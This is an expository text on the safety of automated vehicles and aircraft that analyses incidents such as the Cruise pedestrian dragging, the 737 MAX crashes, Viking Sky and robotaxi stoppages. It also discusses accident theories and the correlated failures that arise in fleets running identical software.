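Putting off an irreversible decision keeps a choice open, which has a value of its own if better information is on the way. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed this in 1974 when writing about the development of natural areas, and Claude Henry showed it separately the same year. Even someone who is not averse to risk and cares only about the average result should count this option value.

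Suppose a commitment gains 10 with a probability of 0.8 and otherwise loses 100. Committing now is worth

0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12

If the decision-maker can pay 2 to find out first, and then commits only when the news is good, the value is

0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 − 2 = 6

The gap of 18 slightly overstates the advantage of learning first, because anyone could also refuse to commit and get zero. Learning first yields 6 more than refusing.

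Arrow and Fisher's undeveloped land stays where it is while people study it. A moving vehicle can't wait so freely, because delay uses up recoverable states. Let q be the chance that the last way out closes while the controller is gathering information, and let that also cost 100. Waiting is then worth

(1 − q) × 8 − q × 100 − 2 = 6 − 108q

Waiting is worse than refusing when q is above 5.6 per cent. But a vehicle in motion may not be able to refuse. If the only options are waiting and committing now, waiting is better until q reaches about 17 per cent.

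So the same advice can be right for a stationary vehicle and fatal for one at speed. When a car is stationary, q is usually close to zero, but when it is travelling at 50 km/h towards a child, q can rise from almost zero to one in under a second. Slowing down is often the best way to gain information, because it lowers q and leaves more time to learn. It also delays arrival and carries some risk of being hit by the car behind.

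### Planning with a way out

A controller can apply this idea by starting a movement only when it already has a safe way to end it. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) describes such a planner for cars with a blocked view. The planner begins in a safe state with an emergency manoeuvre already checked. In each planning cycle, it looks for a short stretch of normal driving followed by a new emergency manoeuvre to a safe state. If it finds a combination that passes the check, the car drives the stretch. Otherwise, the car carries out the emergency manoeuvre from the previous cycle.

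A planner's guarantee of avoiding a collision holds only if its assumptions about other road users are correct. Thierry Fraichard, of the French research institute Inria, explains that if the planner allows for every place that every other road user could reach, the possible positions soon fill the whole road and leave no safe movement. If it works with probabilities instead, it can keep the risk low but can't rule out a collision. Daniel Althoff, Matthias Althoff and colleagues, in *Probabilistic Collision State Checker for Crowded Environments*, chose probabilities for robots moving among people, because a robot that avoided every possible inevitable collision state had to stop and wait too often.

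Fraichard's compromise is "passive motion safety", which guarantees that the vehicle will be at rest if a collision happens. It doesn't protect the car from a lorry that fails to brake, but if every moving object followed the rule, there would be no collisions. The rule can also force the car to drive slowly. If a child could step out from behind a parked van 4 metres ahead, a car that reacts in 0.3 seconds and brakes at 7 m/s² can go no faster than about 20 km/h. Many drivers would find that speed infuriating on a street lined with vans.

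### When stopping is a fallback

The fallback for a driverless car is usually to stop, at the roadside if possible. SAE's standard uses the term "minimal risk condition" for the state the car should end in. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, objects to the name because the standard requires a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash, but not the lowest risk available. A car stopped on a railway crossing would be stable and stopped, but a train could still hit it.

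Even so, stopping works well for a car because it can stay in place on the road without power. But if hundreds of cars stop at once, they can block a city's streets.

A ship that stops its engines keeps moving with the wind and the current. If it drifts at one knot toward a rocky shore two nautical miles away, the crew have two hours before it runs aground. That may be enough time for a repair, or they may be able to anchor if the water is shallow enough. A stopped ship may be in more danger than one under way if it is in a busy shipping lane or heavy seas are hitting its side.

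An aeroplane in flight cannot stop as a fallback, because its wings need moving air to hold it up. It can circle, and *Safe Low-Altitude Navigation in Steep Terrain with Fixed-Wing Aerial Vehicles* (2024) builds safe sets for aircraft near mountains from such repeating paths. But an aeroplane can circle only until its fuel runs out, so any fallback has to end in a landing, whatever the law requires.

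### Cruise in San Francisco, October 2023

Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, ran cars that were intelligent control systems with learned components. On the evening of 2 October 2023, one of them was waiting at a red light beside a Nissan with a human driver. After the light turned green, a woman started across the far side of the junction against her signal. She crossed the Cruise car's lane, then stopped in front of the Nissan because of oncoming traffic. The Nissan hit her, and she ended up in front of the Cruise car.

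Koopman put together the timeline below from an investigation that Cruise commissioned. Times are in seconds from the moment the Cruise car hit the pedestrian.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| −4.8 | Predicted paths of the Nissan and the woman are consistent with a collision, but the software does not consider one |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her |
| −0.78 | She enters the Cruise car's lane, 21.5 feet ahead of it |
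| −0.25 | The software commands braking and steering |
| 0 | The car hits her at 18.6 mph, then runs over her |
| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | The car starts to pull over, dragging her |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connect to the car |
| 8.8 | The car comes to rest about 20 feet further on |

Cruise wrote that its car "unavoidably struck her", which was true by the time the software commanded the brakes. But investigators found that braking half a second earlier, 0.78 seconds before impact, would have avoided contact altogether. The stopping formula gives a rough idea of the margin from that point. At 18.4 mph, braking at 7 m/s², the car needed 4.8 metres to stop and had about 6.6 metres, so the brakes had to act within 0.2 seconds, but the software took 0.5 seconds to command them.

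The car had also reduced its margin earlier by accelerating from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while the woman was crossing its lane. It did so because a learned component predicted that she would be clear by the time the car arrived. The prediction was correct, but it did not cover the possibility that she would come back. If the car had stayed at 13.5 mph and she had reappeared at the same distance, the brakes would have had 0.65 seconds to act. That might have been just enough to avoid her, or at least to hit her much more slowly.

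The dragging is harder to excuse. The software classified the crash as a side impact, so the car pulled over, as programmed, instead of making an emergency stop. Cruise added that a map error contributed, because the car was already in the outermost lane. The trapped woman's legs were in view of one camera, but the software neither classified nor tracked them. The car finally stopped because a slipping wheel triggered a degraded mode. Without that, Koopman notes, it might have dragged her for up to 100 feet. The investigators found no broken hardware or software.

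The car was stationary and remote staff would have seen what had happened within seconds, so a short wait would have had very little downside. Instead, the car paused for a twentieth of a second before moving again. Fast reactions help a controller before an impact, but they did harm here, where nothing required a quick decision. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) concludes that waiting for remote confirmation would have avoided the dragging entirely. The woman survived, with severe injuries.

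Moving a car out of traffic after a crash can make sense, because another vehicle may hit it. San Francisco had also complained for months about Cruise cars blocking streets and obstructing emergency crews, and Koopman suspects that this criticism influenced the design. But the investigators themselves accepted that an alert human driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without looking.

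Cruise recalled 950 vehicles that November. According to NHTSA's recall notice, further movement after a crash can increase the risk of injury. Cruise told the regulator that its new software would have kept the car where it was. Cruise had gone out of business by the time NHTSA (2025) closed its investigation, so there is little evidence of how the new software would have handled a different collision.

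### Waymo in Santa Monica, January 2026

At about 8:30 am on 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo car was driving past a queue of stopped vehicles near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. A nine-year-old girl got out of one, went round the front and ran across the road. The next vehicle ahead in the queue, a large SUV, hid her. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the Waymo car was travelling at 17 mph, braked and struck her. She fell, walked to the kerb and reported minor injuries.

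Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) reports that the car had slowed to under 6 mph before contact, and that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph, according to the company's model. Both figures are Waymo's own, and the NTSB's preliminary account gives no impact speed. If they are right, the car hit her with less than a fifth of the energy it would have had at 14 mph. At a braking rate of 7 m/s², starting to brake just 0.3 seconds earlier accounts for the whole difference in speed.

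The attentive driver in Waymo's model is a demanding standard, since no real person always has their eyes on the danger. But the simulated driver starts from the speed and position the car had chosen, which favors the car because the model tests only the reaction and not whether 17 mph was a sensible speed.

A rough calculation from Waymo's figures suggests that a car travelling at 15 mph would have stopped before reaching the girl, if she had appeared at the same distance and it had braked equally hard. Hard braking over a given distance reduces the square of the speed by the same amount, whatever the starting speed. Waymo's car slowed from 17 to 6 mph, a reduction of 17² − 6² = 253, which is more than the 15² = 225 needed to stop from 15 mph. The slower car would also have covered less ground before its brakes acted. The limit at the place of the collision was 25 mph, but a 15 mph zone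 had ended only about 40 feet earlier.

Many parents would have driven down that street faster than 17 mph. Police said the girl crossed away from the crosswalk and the crossing guard (Santa Monica Daily Press, *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo-student collision near elementary school*). Even so, children running out from between cars are among the most predictable dangers outside a school in the morning. NHTSA (2026) opened an investigation into whether the car drove cautiously enough in those surroundings and how it responded after the impact. The NTSB had not published a probable cause by September 2026.

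After the impact, the car stopped in its lane and stayed there, which the Cruise car had not done. A remote assistance agent in Michigan phoned the emergency services and only later directed the car to the kerb.

### Automatic ground-collision avoidance

Fighter pilots sometimes fly a working aircraft into the ground because they are disoriented, are concentrating on a target or have passed out in a hard turn. According to US Air Force statistics, these crashes caused about three-quarters of F-16 pilot deaths. Earlier systems sounded a warning, which an unconscious pilot cannot act on.

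In 2014 the Air Force began fitting F-16s with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS. It continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled upright and pulled up at about 5 g, and compares that path with a stored map of the terrain. When the predicted path is about to touch the ground and the pilot has done nothing, the system flies the manoeuvre itself and then gives back control. Auto GCAS is conventional automation, with a fixed manoeuvre and no learned component.

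A simple estimate shows how early it has to act. If an aircraft dives at an angle γ and pulls up at n times the force of gravity g, it loses roughly

height = v² × (1 − cos γ) / ((n − 1)g)

An aircraft diving at 50 degrees and 330 metres a second loses about 1,000 metres of height in a 5 g pull-out, not counting the height it loses while rolling upright. As with the car and the wall, doubling the speed quadruples the distance needed.

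The designers deliberately made the system intervene as late as possible. Their first aim was to do no harm, then to stay out of the pilot's way, and then to avoid collisions. Fighter pilots fly low on purpose, and they would switch the system off if it kept taking over when they had the aircraft under control. Acting late has little downside in this case because the system already has the information it needs about the terrain, the aircraft's path and the pilot's failure to react.

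In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn of more than 8 g. His F-16 dived from about 17,000 feet with the engine at full power and went supersonic while his instructor shouted at him over the radio to recover. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) began to pull the aircraft up below 9,000 feet, and the student regained consciousness during the pull-up.

By 2020 the Air Force credited the system with saving about ten pilots. Each case requires a judgment that the pilot would not have recovered alone, but the recordings show how little time was left, and this is more direct evidence than a comparison of accident rates. The system protects only against terrain on its map and does not prevent collisions with other aircraft.

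### The first emergency use of an automatic landing

Garmin, an American maker of aircraft electronics, built Autoland to land small aircraft when the pilot can no longer fly. A passenger can activate it by pressing a button, or it can activate itself. It compares the airports within reach by runway, distance, weather and fuel, flies to one, lands and stops on the runway. It chooses the airport by a form of optimisation and flies much like a standard autopilot. Garmin has not described any learned component in it.

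On 20 December 2025 a Beechcraft King Air B200, a twin-engined turboprop, suddenly lost cabin pressure after leaving Aspen, Colorado. According to McMillin's *Super King Air 200 Deploys Garmin Autoland During Depressurization*, it was the first aircraft to use Garmin's Autoland system in an emergency. The aircraft dated from 1984 and had received Autoland in February 2025, according to King Air Magazine.

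The aircraft was at 23,000 feet, where a person without extra oxygen can think clearly for perhaps five minutes. The pilot may not notice this deadline passing, because lack of oxygen dulls judgement first. Autoland activated itself and landed the aircraft at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport, near Denver, without injuries.

Both pilots were conscious, although early reports assumed that they had collapsed. Flying's *Garmin Autoland Passes First Real World Test* reports that they chose to monitor the system and leave it engaged because the flying conditions were complex. The landing therefore shows that the equipment works in a real emergency, but not that anyone would otherwise have died. Thurber (2025), in *King Air B200 Lands After Garmin Autoland Activation*, records that the King Air flew on to Oklahoma City the next day, this time at 11,000 feet. Because the pilots could disconnect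 Autoland at any time, they risked very little by letting it start. By contrast, nobody was in a position to cancel the Cruise car's pull-over before it hurt the woman underneath.

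## Complex systems and failures shared by a whole fleet

Auto GCAS and Autoland each take over one aircraft in one kind of emergency, so engineers could test most of the situations the equipment would face. But many accidents come from untested interactions among sensors, software, maintenance and crews. Identical software adds another danger, because a software fault in one vehicle is present in all the others.

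### Perrow's normal accidents

After the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, the sociologist Charles Perrow concluded that some technologies will have accidents however well people design and run them. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he named two conditions that together make accidents unavoidable.

In a system with complex interactions, parts affect each other in ways that nobody planned and operators can't quickly understand. For example, a leaking pipe might drip onto the wiring of the sensor that should report the leak. In a tightly coupled system, each step follows quickly from the last in a fixed order, with little slack and no chance to pause. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so staff have time to fix a timetabling mistake. An airliner in flight is both complex and tightly coupled, so several small failures can combine before the crew work out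 what is happening.

Perrow used "normal" to mean inherent in the system, not frequent. He thought most accidents had simpler causes, such as the failure of a single part. He also saw a problem with safety equipment, because every extra alarm or backup is another part that can interact with the rest.

Intelligent control can increase or decrease both of the conditions in Perrow's theory, complexity and tight coupling. For example, software that acts within half a second tightens coupling by leaving people less time to intervene, while a car that slows down early loosens it by allowing more time to respond. The theory doesn't predict which effect will be larger. The Australian sociologist Andrew Hopkins objected in 1999 that the two conditions are too loosely defined to measure. After any accident, someone can say that the system was complex and tightly coupled.

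### Leveson's control view

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, treats an accident as a failure of control. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), the controllers include software, pilots, managers and regulators. Each has to keep a process within safe limits, and needs feedback and a reasonably accurate model of that process. Even when no part is broken, a control action can be missing, wrong or badly timed, or it can stop too soon or go on too long.

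The crash of Lufthansa 2904 in Warsaw in 1993 shows how that can happen. The flight computers on the Airbus A320, which were conventional automation, released the main braking devices only when sensors showed that the aircraft was on the ground, so that nobody could deploy them in the air. The runway was very wet, and the pilots, expecting a crosswind, put the right wheels down first. The left wheels touched down about nine seconds later, which delayed much of the braking. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway and hit an embankment, and two people died. The computers worked as specified, but the specification's definition of "landed" did not fit this landing.

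Perrow would expect some accidents like this whatever engineers do. Leveson thinks engineers can prevent many by asking beforehand which control actions would be unsafe and in what circumstances. Her method is more useful to a designer, but it still depends on somebody anticipating a case such as a landing on one set of wheels.

### Organisations that rarely fail

In the 1980s Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, at the University of California, Berkeley, asked why some organisations with dangerous technology had so few accidents. They studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), the company whose substation fire cut power in San Francisco in 2025.

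They found constant training on the carriers and several people watching every landing. Even a junior sailor could stop a landing that looked unsafe. In calm periods people followed rank and procedure, but in an emergency they deferred to whoever knew most about the problem. This switching answered one of Perrow's arguments, that no organisation could combine the strict central control that tight coupling needs with the local freedom that complexity needs.

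The political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories against the history of American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) and found a long series of near-disasters that fitted Perrow's theory better. The Berkeley researchers had also chosen organisations that were already successful, so they couldn't show that the same habits were missing where accidents happened. Some of those organisations also had more slack than it might seem, because an air traffic controller can put more distance between aircraft and a pilot who fails to land on a carrier can go round again.

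The research still gives a reason to be careful about removing people. The safest organisations it studied relied on staff who noticed small oddities on the spot, and a driverless car has nobody aboard to do this. The car's operator gets recordings from every journey, which no carrier had in the 1980s, but they help only if someone reviews them.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX killed 346 people. The software involved was conventional automation, with no learned component.

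The MAX's engines are larger than those of earlier 737s and mounted higher and further forward, so they tend to lift the nose when the aircraft is at a steep angle to the airflow. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to counter this by tilting the horizontal tail to push the nose down when a sensor indicated that the angle was too steep. The aircraft had a sensor on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one of them on each flight.

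In its first design, MCAS activated only when both the angle of attack and the g-force were high, and it could tilt the tail by at most 0.6 degrees. When Boeing extended MCAS to slower flight, where the tail has less effect, it dropped the g-force condition and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. That limit applied to each activation, not the total. If a pilot corrected the tail and the sensor still showed a high angle of attack, MCAS could activate again five seconds later.

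Boeing assumed that pilots would react to a wrong tail movement within a few seconds and, if necessary, switch off the motor that moved the tail. It tested this assumption in simulators, but the NTSB pointed out in 2019 that the tests left out the other warnings a faulty sensor would set off at the same time. The pilots' manuals did not explain MCAS.

On 29 October 2018, one sensor on Lion Air 610 gave a reading about 21 degrees too high, probably because a repair shop had miscalibrated it. From take-off, a stall warning shook the captain's control column, and the two pilots' speed and height displays disagreed. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down, and the captain corrected it more than 20 times. He then handed over to the first officer, whose corrections were weaker, and the aircraft dived into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people aboard. The same aircraft had the same fault the day before,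 but that crew, helped by a third pilot travelling in the cockpit, switched off the tail motor and landed safely.

Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people, after another false sensor reading. Its crew switched off the motor, as Boeing had advised after the first crash. But at their speed, the force on the tail was apparently too great for them to move it with the hand wheel. They turned the motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

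The 737 MAX crashes fit Leveson's account closely, because nearly everything aboard except the sensor worked as specified. MCAS received false feedback, and its designers had made wrong assumptions about how pilots would respond. The crashes fit Perrow's account less well. The interactions confused the crews, but the dependence on one sensor was visible in the design, and engineers could have removed it without foreseeing an unusual combination of events.

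The fault was in every MAX, but it became dangerous only when an aircraft's own sensor failed, so the two crashes came more than four months apart. That interval gave the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) time to act. After the Lion Air crash, the agency estimated that an uncorrected fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, but it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. Regulators grounded the whole fleet only after the second crash.

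### *Viking Sky*

A ship's machinery can interact just as badly. On 23 March 2019, the cruise ship *Viking Sky* lost all power in a storm off Hustadvika, a notoriously dangerous stretch of the Norwegian coast, with 1,374 people aboard. According to the Norwegian Safety Investigation Authority (NSIA) report *Loss of propulsion and near grounding of Viking Sky, Hustadvika, Norway* (2024), the ship came within about its own length of running aground.

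*Viking Sky* had four diesel generators, one of them out of service. The other three had too little lubricating oil in their tanks. As the ship pitched and rolled, the oil moved away from the suction pipes, which drew in air. The oil pressure fell, and the engines' protection systems shut down all three. These systems were conventional automation and worked as designed. An engine without oil pressure can soon destroy itself, so stopping it is sensible in port, but off a rocky shore a captain might prefer to ruin an engine and have a few more minutes of power.

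The ship's motion was well within the limits its tanks should have tolerated. Nobody had calculated the real limits or told the crew how full to keep the tanks. In 2016, engineers on a sister ship had asked the engine maker about this, but it could not give a clear answer because the shipyard had designed the tanks. The company that managed the ships knew of the exchange but issued no guidance until after the accident.

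Two of the engines had set off low-oil alarms during the voyage, but the engineers had gradually stopped trusting the unreliable remote sensors. After the blackout, about 1,000 alarms sounded in ten seconds, with no distinction between critical and minor ones. The crew had never practised recovering from a complete blackout without a standby generator, and they needed 39 minutes to get both propulsion motors working. The ship would otherwise have grounded before the first rescue helicopter or tug arrived.

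The Norwegian Maritime Authority rejects some of the report's conclusions and recommendations, though it describes the same low oil levels. The case shows the limits of duplicate machinery even if investigators disagree about who should have acted. If each engine had a 1 in 1,000 chance of stopping in such a storm, and the causes were unrelated, all three would stop in one storm in a billion on average. When the engines share a tank design, low oil levels and the same waves, the chance of losing all three could be almost as high as the chance of losing one. NSIA adds that a fourth engine with equally little oil might not have prevented the blackout.

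### What identical software changes

The same arithmetic applies across a fleet. Suppose 1,000 vehicles each have a 0.001 chance of failing on a given day. The expected number of failures is 1,000 × 0.001 = 1 a day, whether the causes are separate or shared. The variance, the average squared distance from that expected number, is very different:

separate causes: N × p × (1 − p) = 0.999

one shared cause: N² × p × (1 − p) = 999

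| 1,000 vehicles | Separate causes | One shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| Average failures a day | 1 | 1 |
| Variance | About 1 | 999 |
| Chance of a day with no failures | 37% | 99.9% |
| Chance of 10 or more in a day | About 1 in 9 million | 1 in 1,000 |

Real fleets fall between the two columns. If ρ is the correlation between any two vehicles' failures, the variance is N × p × (1 − p) × (1 + (N − 1)ρ). A correlation of 0.01 raises the variance from about 1 to about 11, so even a small shared cause matters in a large fleet.

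The variance in the number of failures affects the total harm because a city has a limited number of people who can move stalled cars. Suppose they can clear 50 an hour. If separate causes stall about 1,000 cars over 1,000 days, each car blocks the road for about a fiftieth of an hour, for a total of about 20 hours. If a shared cause stalls all 1,000 at once, the last car waits 20 hours and the total is about 10,000 hours, or 500 times as much obstruction from the same number of failures.

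A fault in shared software makes a whole fleet fail at once only if something triggers it in many vehicles at the same time. In each 737 MAX crash, the trigger was a sensor on that aircraft, but a solar storm, a power cut or a lost network connection can affect thousands of vehicles together.

### The A320 recall

On 30 October 2025, JetBlue flight 1230 from Cancún to Newark was cruising at 35,000 feet in smooth air when its nose dropped. The aircraft, an Airbus A320, lost only about 100 feet, but four flight attendants and 18 passengers had minor injuries, according to NTSB Reports (2025), an independent archive of the agency's records. The crew diverted to Tampa. BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue* describes a nose-down movement that lasted four or five seconds before the autopilot corrected it. The movement probably happened as control passed from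 one elevator aileron computer (ELAC) to another. These computers are conventional automation that moves control surfaces on the tail and wings.

On 28 November, Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation could corrupt data the flight controls need. The radiation can flip a single bit in a computer's memory, turning a stored 0 into a 1. Engineers have known this for decades and normally protect against it. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) says that a software update made the computers vulnerable. Computers running earlier versions were not affected, according to AeroMorning. In *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?*, a contributor to a mailing list for safety engineers found it astonishing that developers had got the system right and then introduced a fault while developing it further.

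About 6,000 aircraft might have had the weakness, but regulators mention only one event in their directives. Whether a bit flips on any one aircraft is largely a matter of chance, and most flips would do nothing. In the worst case, though, a rare flip could make an elevator move without a command and overload the aircraft's structure, according to EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026). A strong solar storm would raise this risk for every affected aircraft in the region at once.

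The July 2026 directive still lists the computer's malfunction only as a "possible contributing factor" in the JetBlue event. Regulators had ordered the change without waiting for proof, which was surely right given the worst case. The change took a few hours' work on each aircraft and caused a weekend of delays.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a PG&E substation cut power to almost a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo's cars, which use learned components, are designed to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from remote staff. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a surge in these requests created a backlog and delayed the answers.

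At a hearing on 2 March 2026, the city's supervisors cited data that Waymo had given to the state, showing 1,593 stoppages. Each lasted at least two minutes, according to *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026). The county's transportation authority, SFCTA, reports more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but it appears to have counted stoppages as cars. A Waymo spokesperson told The Voice of San Francisco that just over 800 cars had entered the area, so some must have stalled more than once. There was roughly one stoppage for every four or five dark signals crossed, although ordinary gridlock may have caused some of the stoppages.

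People had to retrieve cars by hand in at least 63 cases. At least three cars got in the way of emergency services, delaying one ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. The city's emergency department called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and The Voice of San Francisco reports that one employee spent 53 minutes on hold. According to Supervisor Bilal Mahmood, the law requires an answer within 30 seconds.

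Waymo told the hearing that it has about 70 remote assistants, in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines. It refused to give the ratio of remote staff to cars in operation. Its school-bus recall that month covered 3,067 vehicles, which would be about 44 per assistant, but neither figure shows how many assistants or cars were working that evening.

Cars that can cross thousands of dark junctions may still come to a halt, as a simple model illustrates. Suppose an assistant needs 30 seconds for each request, so 70 assistants can answer 140 requests a minute. If each of 800 cars drives for ten minutes between requests, fewer than 80 requests arrive each minute, and hardly any car waits. If the blackout spreads and the cars drive for only two minutes between requests, the queue grows until each car waits about three minutes. The cars then spend about two-thirds of their time standing still. This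 happens without any fault or change in the software, because the fleet is large enough to send requests faster than the assistants can answer them.

Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when it had fewer cars, and said that they had worked in smaller power cuts. The failure was an accident in Leveson's sense, because each request was reasonable for one car but nobody had controlled the total. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff may have had to free particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats every car as independent. He also argues that a car that pauses in a live traffic lane while it waits for help might belong at SAE Level 3 instead of Level 4, because it still depends on a person.

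At the same hearing, Waymo claimed that its cars had 88 per cent fewer crashes causing serious injury in San Francisco than human drivers did. The company's own figure may be correct, but the blackout would barely change it, because a crash rate doesn't count delays such as an ambulance arriving 40 minutes late.

### The Wuhan stoppage

At 20:57 on 31 March 2026, robotaxis from Apollo Go, a service run by the Chinese technology company Baidu, began to stop on main roads and elevated expressways in Wuhan. TechNode, which takes the time from a police notice, describes cars standing in fast lanes with their hazard lights flashing. A traffic officer estimated that at least 100 had stopped, according to Reuters (2026). The police reported no injuries, but Wang, in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, mentions videos of stopped cars that other vehicles had hit from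 behind. Some passengers were stranded for hours.

The police gave the only official explanation, a "system failure", which explains little. Apollo Go's customer service staff mentioned network problems, according to EVMagz, but Baidu made no official statement about the cause. At the end of April, Alvarez (2026), in *China suspends robotaxi permits after Baidu Apollo Go outage in Wuhan*, still described the cause as unconfirmed.

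Apollo Go's cars contain learned components, but nothing published suggests that any of these components failed. If the cars lost a connection they needed, each may have correctly followed its fallback procedure by stopping. But a hundred simultaneous stops, some of them in the fast lane of an elevated road, are much more dangerous than one, because drivers coming up behind don't expect them and passengers have nowhere safe to go. The cars in Wuhan appear to have stopped within a short time of one another, which looks more like a single shared fault than what happened in San Francisco, where the cars mostly slowed down together as a queue grew.

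The authorities suspended Baidu's whole service in Wuhan, and S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *Mainland China halts new Level 4 robo-taxi licenses* reports that regulators stopped issuing new licences across the country. The halt therefore also affected other companies, whose software may have had nothing to do with the failure.

### One correction for every vehicle

Engineers can also correct a fault in shared software across a whole fleet. Airbus (2025) reported that by 1 December 2025, three days after the alert, fewer than 100 of the roughly 6,000 A320-family aircraft still needed the change. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) estimated that about 550 of the 2,007 American aircraft it covered might need work, at three hours each.

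The work was quick because engineers mostly just had to reinstall an earlier version of the software. The 737 MAX had no safe earlier version, so Boeing had to design a new one and prove it was safe, and American airlines waited until November 2020 for permission to fly the plane again. The corrected MCAS compares the readings from both sensors and stays off if they differ too much. It acts only once each time the angle becomes too steep, and pilots can always overcome it with the control column.

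After the blackout, Waymo began sending every car information about regional power cuts so that the cars could cross dark junctions with less hesitation. This ought to reduce requests, but as with the disputed school-bus correction, sending out the update doesn't prove that it works, and a full test would need another large blackout.

Updates can also spread faults, as the A320's did. In July 2024 a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and forced airlines to cancel thousands of flights, although no aircraft's controls had failed. Some airlines protect themselves by delaying updates. *Why U.S. airlines balked at adopting Boeing’s latest 737 Max software versions* (Ostrower, 2026) reports that U.S. airlines have avoided newer flight-management software, which is separate from MCAS, for years because of its glitches, and prefer a version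 nearly a decade old. That October the FAA reviewed one of the bugs, which can appear when a pilot breaks off a landing, and decided that it posed no safety risk because pilots keep full control and get clear indications.

An operator can get some of the benefit of waiting by releasing an update in stages. If a fleet drives two million miles a week and an update causes a dangerous error once in 100,000 miles, releasing it to every car at once will lead to about 40 errors in two weeks. If a tenth of the cars get it first, there will be about four in that time, and the chance of seeing at least one is 98 per cent. But a good correction will also reach the other cars two weeks late. A trial like this would almost certainly miss a fault that appears only when a third of the city loses power.

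Corrections should reduce the average number of failures over the years. They do less to reduce the number on the worst day, because the vehicles remain identical after each correction and will all share the next unknown fault.

### Diverse redundancy

Engineers can make shared failures less likely by using backups that do the same job in different ways. *Viking Sky* had redundant engines, but all three were diesels with the same oil tanks. A large battery would not have needed lubricating oil. The redundant Pitot probes on Air France 447 were also identical, and they iced up together.

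Diversity reduces joint failure, but rarely as much as one might hope. Suppose two teams write separate programs for the same task, and let θ be the chance that such a program fails on a particular input. Some inputs are harder than others, so θ varies. If p is its average, the chance that both programs fail on a random input is

average of θ² = p² + variance of θ

If every input is equally difficult and p is 0.001, both programs fail together once in a million inputs. If instead each program fails one time in ten on 1 per cent of inputs and never on the rest, the average is still 0.001, but they fail together once in 10,000 inputs. Adding the second program still cuts failures to a tenth, but a designer who assumed independence would underestimate the rate of joint failure by a factor of 100.

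Knight and Leveson tested whether independently written programs fail independently, in an experiment published in 1986. Programmers at two American universities worked separately to write 27 programs from one specification, and the researchers ran each program on a million test cases. Most of the programs were very reliable, and six never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the cases, far more than independence would predict, because the programmers had found the same parts of the problem difficult.

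The A320 is a well-known example of diverse design. The first backup for an elevator aileron computer is normally a second computer of the same type, but if both fail, a computer with a different processor and software can take over the elevators. This design could have kept the JetBlue aircraft under control if both had failed completely, but it did not prevent a few seconds of wrong movement that threw people around the cabin.

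Diverse programs also don't help when the specification is wrong. If two teams had each built MCAS from Boeing's original requirements, both programs would have pushed the nose down based on a single sensor's reading. Adding a second sensor can reveal a disagreement but not which reading is false, so the designer needs a third sensor or a safe response to the disagreement. MCAS can respond by staying off, but a fly-by-wire aircraft's main flight computers have to keep running because the pilots need them to move the control surfaces.

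An ensemble of learned components trained on the same images provides little diversity. A radar with a hand-written rule for obstacles ahead is a better check on a camera network, because fog or a strange paint pattern is less likely to affect both. The extra channel can also raise false alarms, and somebody has to decide which channel prevails when the two disagree, which adds a new interaction of the kind that worried Perrow.

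Cities can also have diversity between fleets. If four companies with unrelated software each ran 250 of the 1,000 vehicles in the earlier example, the average would still be one failure a day, but the variance would fall from 999 to about 250. Large failures would happen four times as often but be a quarter of the size, which is easier for a fire service to handle. The gain would disappear if all four companies relied on the same mobile network and it went down.

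## Failures caused by optimisation

Diverse backups can't make up for a wrong specification, such as the one for MCAS. An optimising controller can also work as designed and still choose a dangerous action, because that action scores best on its objective function.

Optimisation can cause failures in four ways. Designers may set the penalty for a missed hazard too low compared with the penalty for a false alarm. The formula that the system optimises may measure something that only resembles what they want. Its inputs may be uncertain estimates, so the plan with the best score is often just the one whose errors most inflate its score. Or the formula may leave out a safety margin, which the optimiser then uses up to save time or fuel.

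### False alarms and missed hazards

Suppose a car's software estimates that there is a probability p of a person in the car's path. If the car brakes and nobody is there, the cost is c_f, for a false alarm. If it drives on and somebody is there, the cost is c_m, for a miss. Braking costs (1 − p) × c_f on average and driving on costs p × c_m, so braking is the better choice when

p × c_m > (1 − p) × c_f, and therefore p > c_f/(c_f + c_m)

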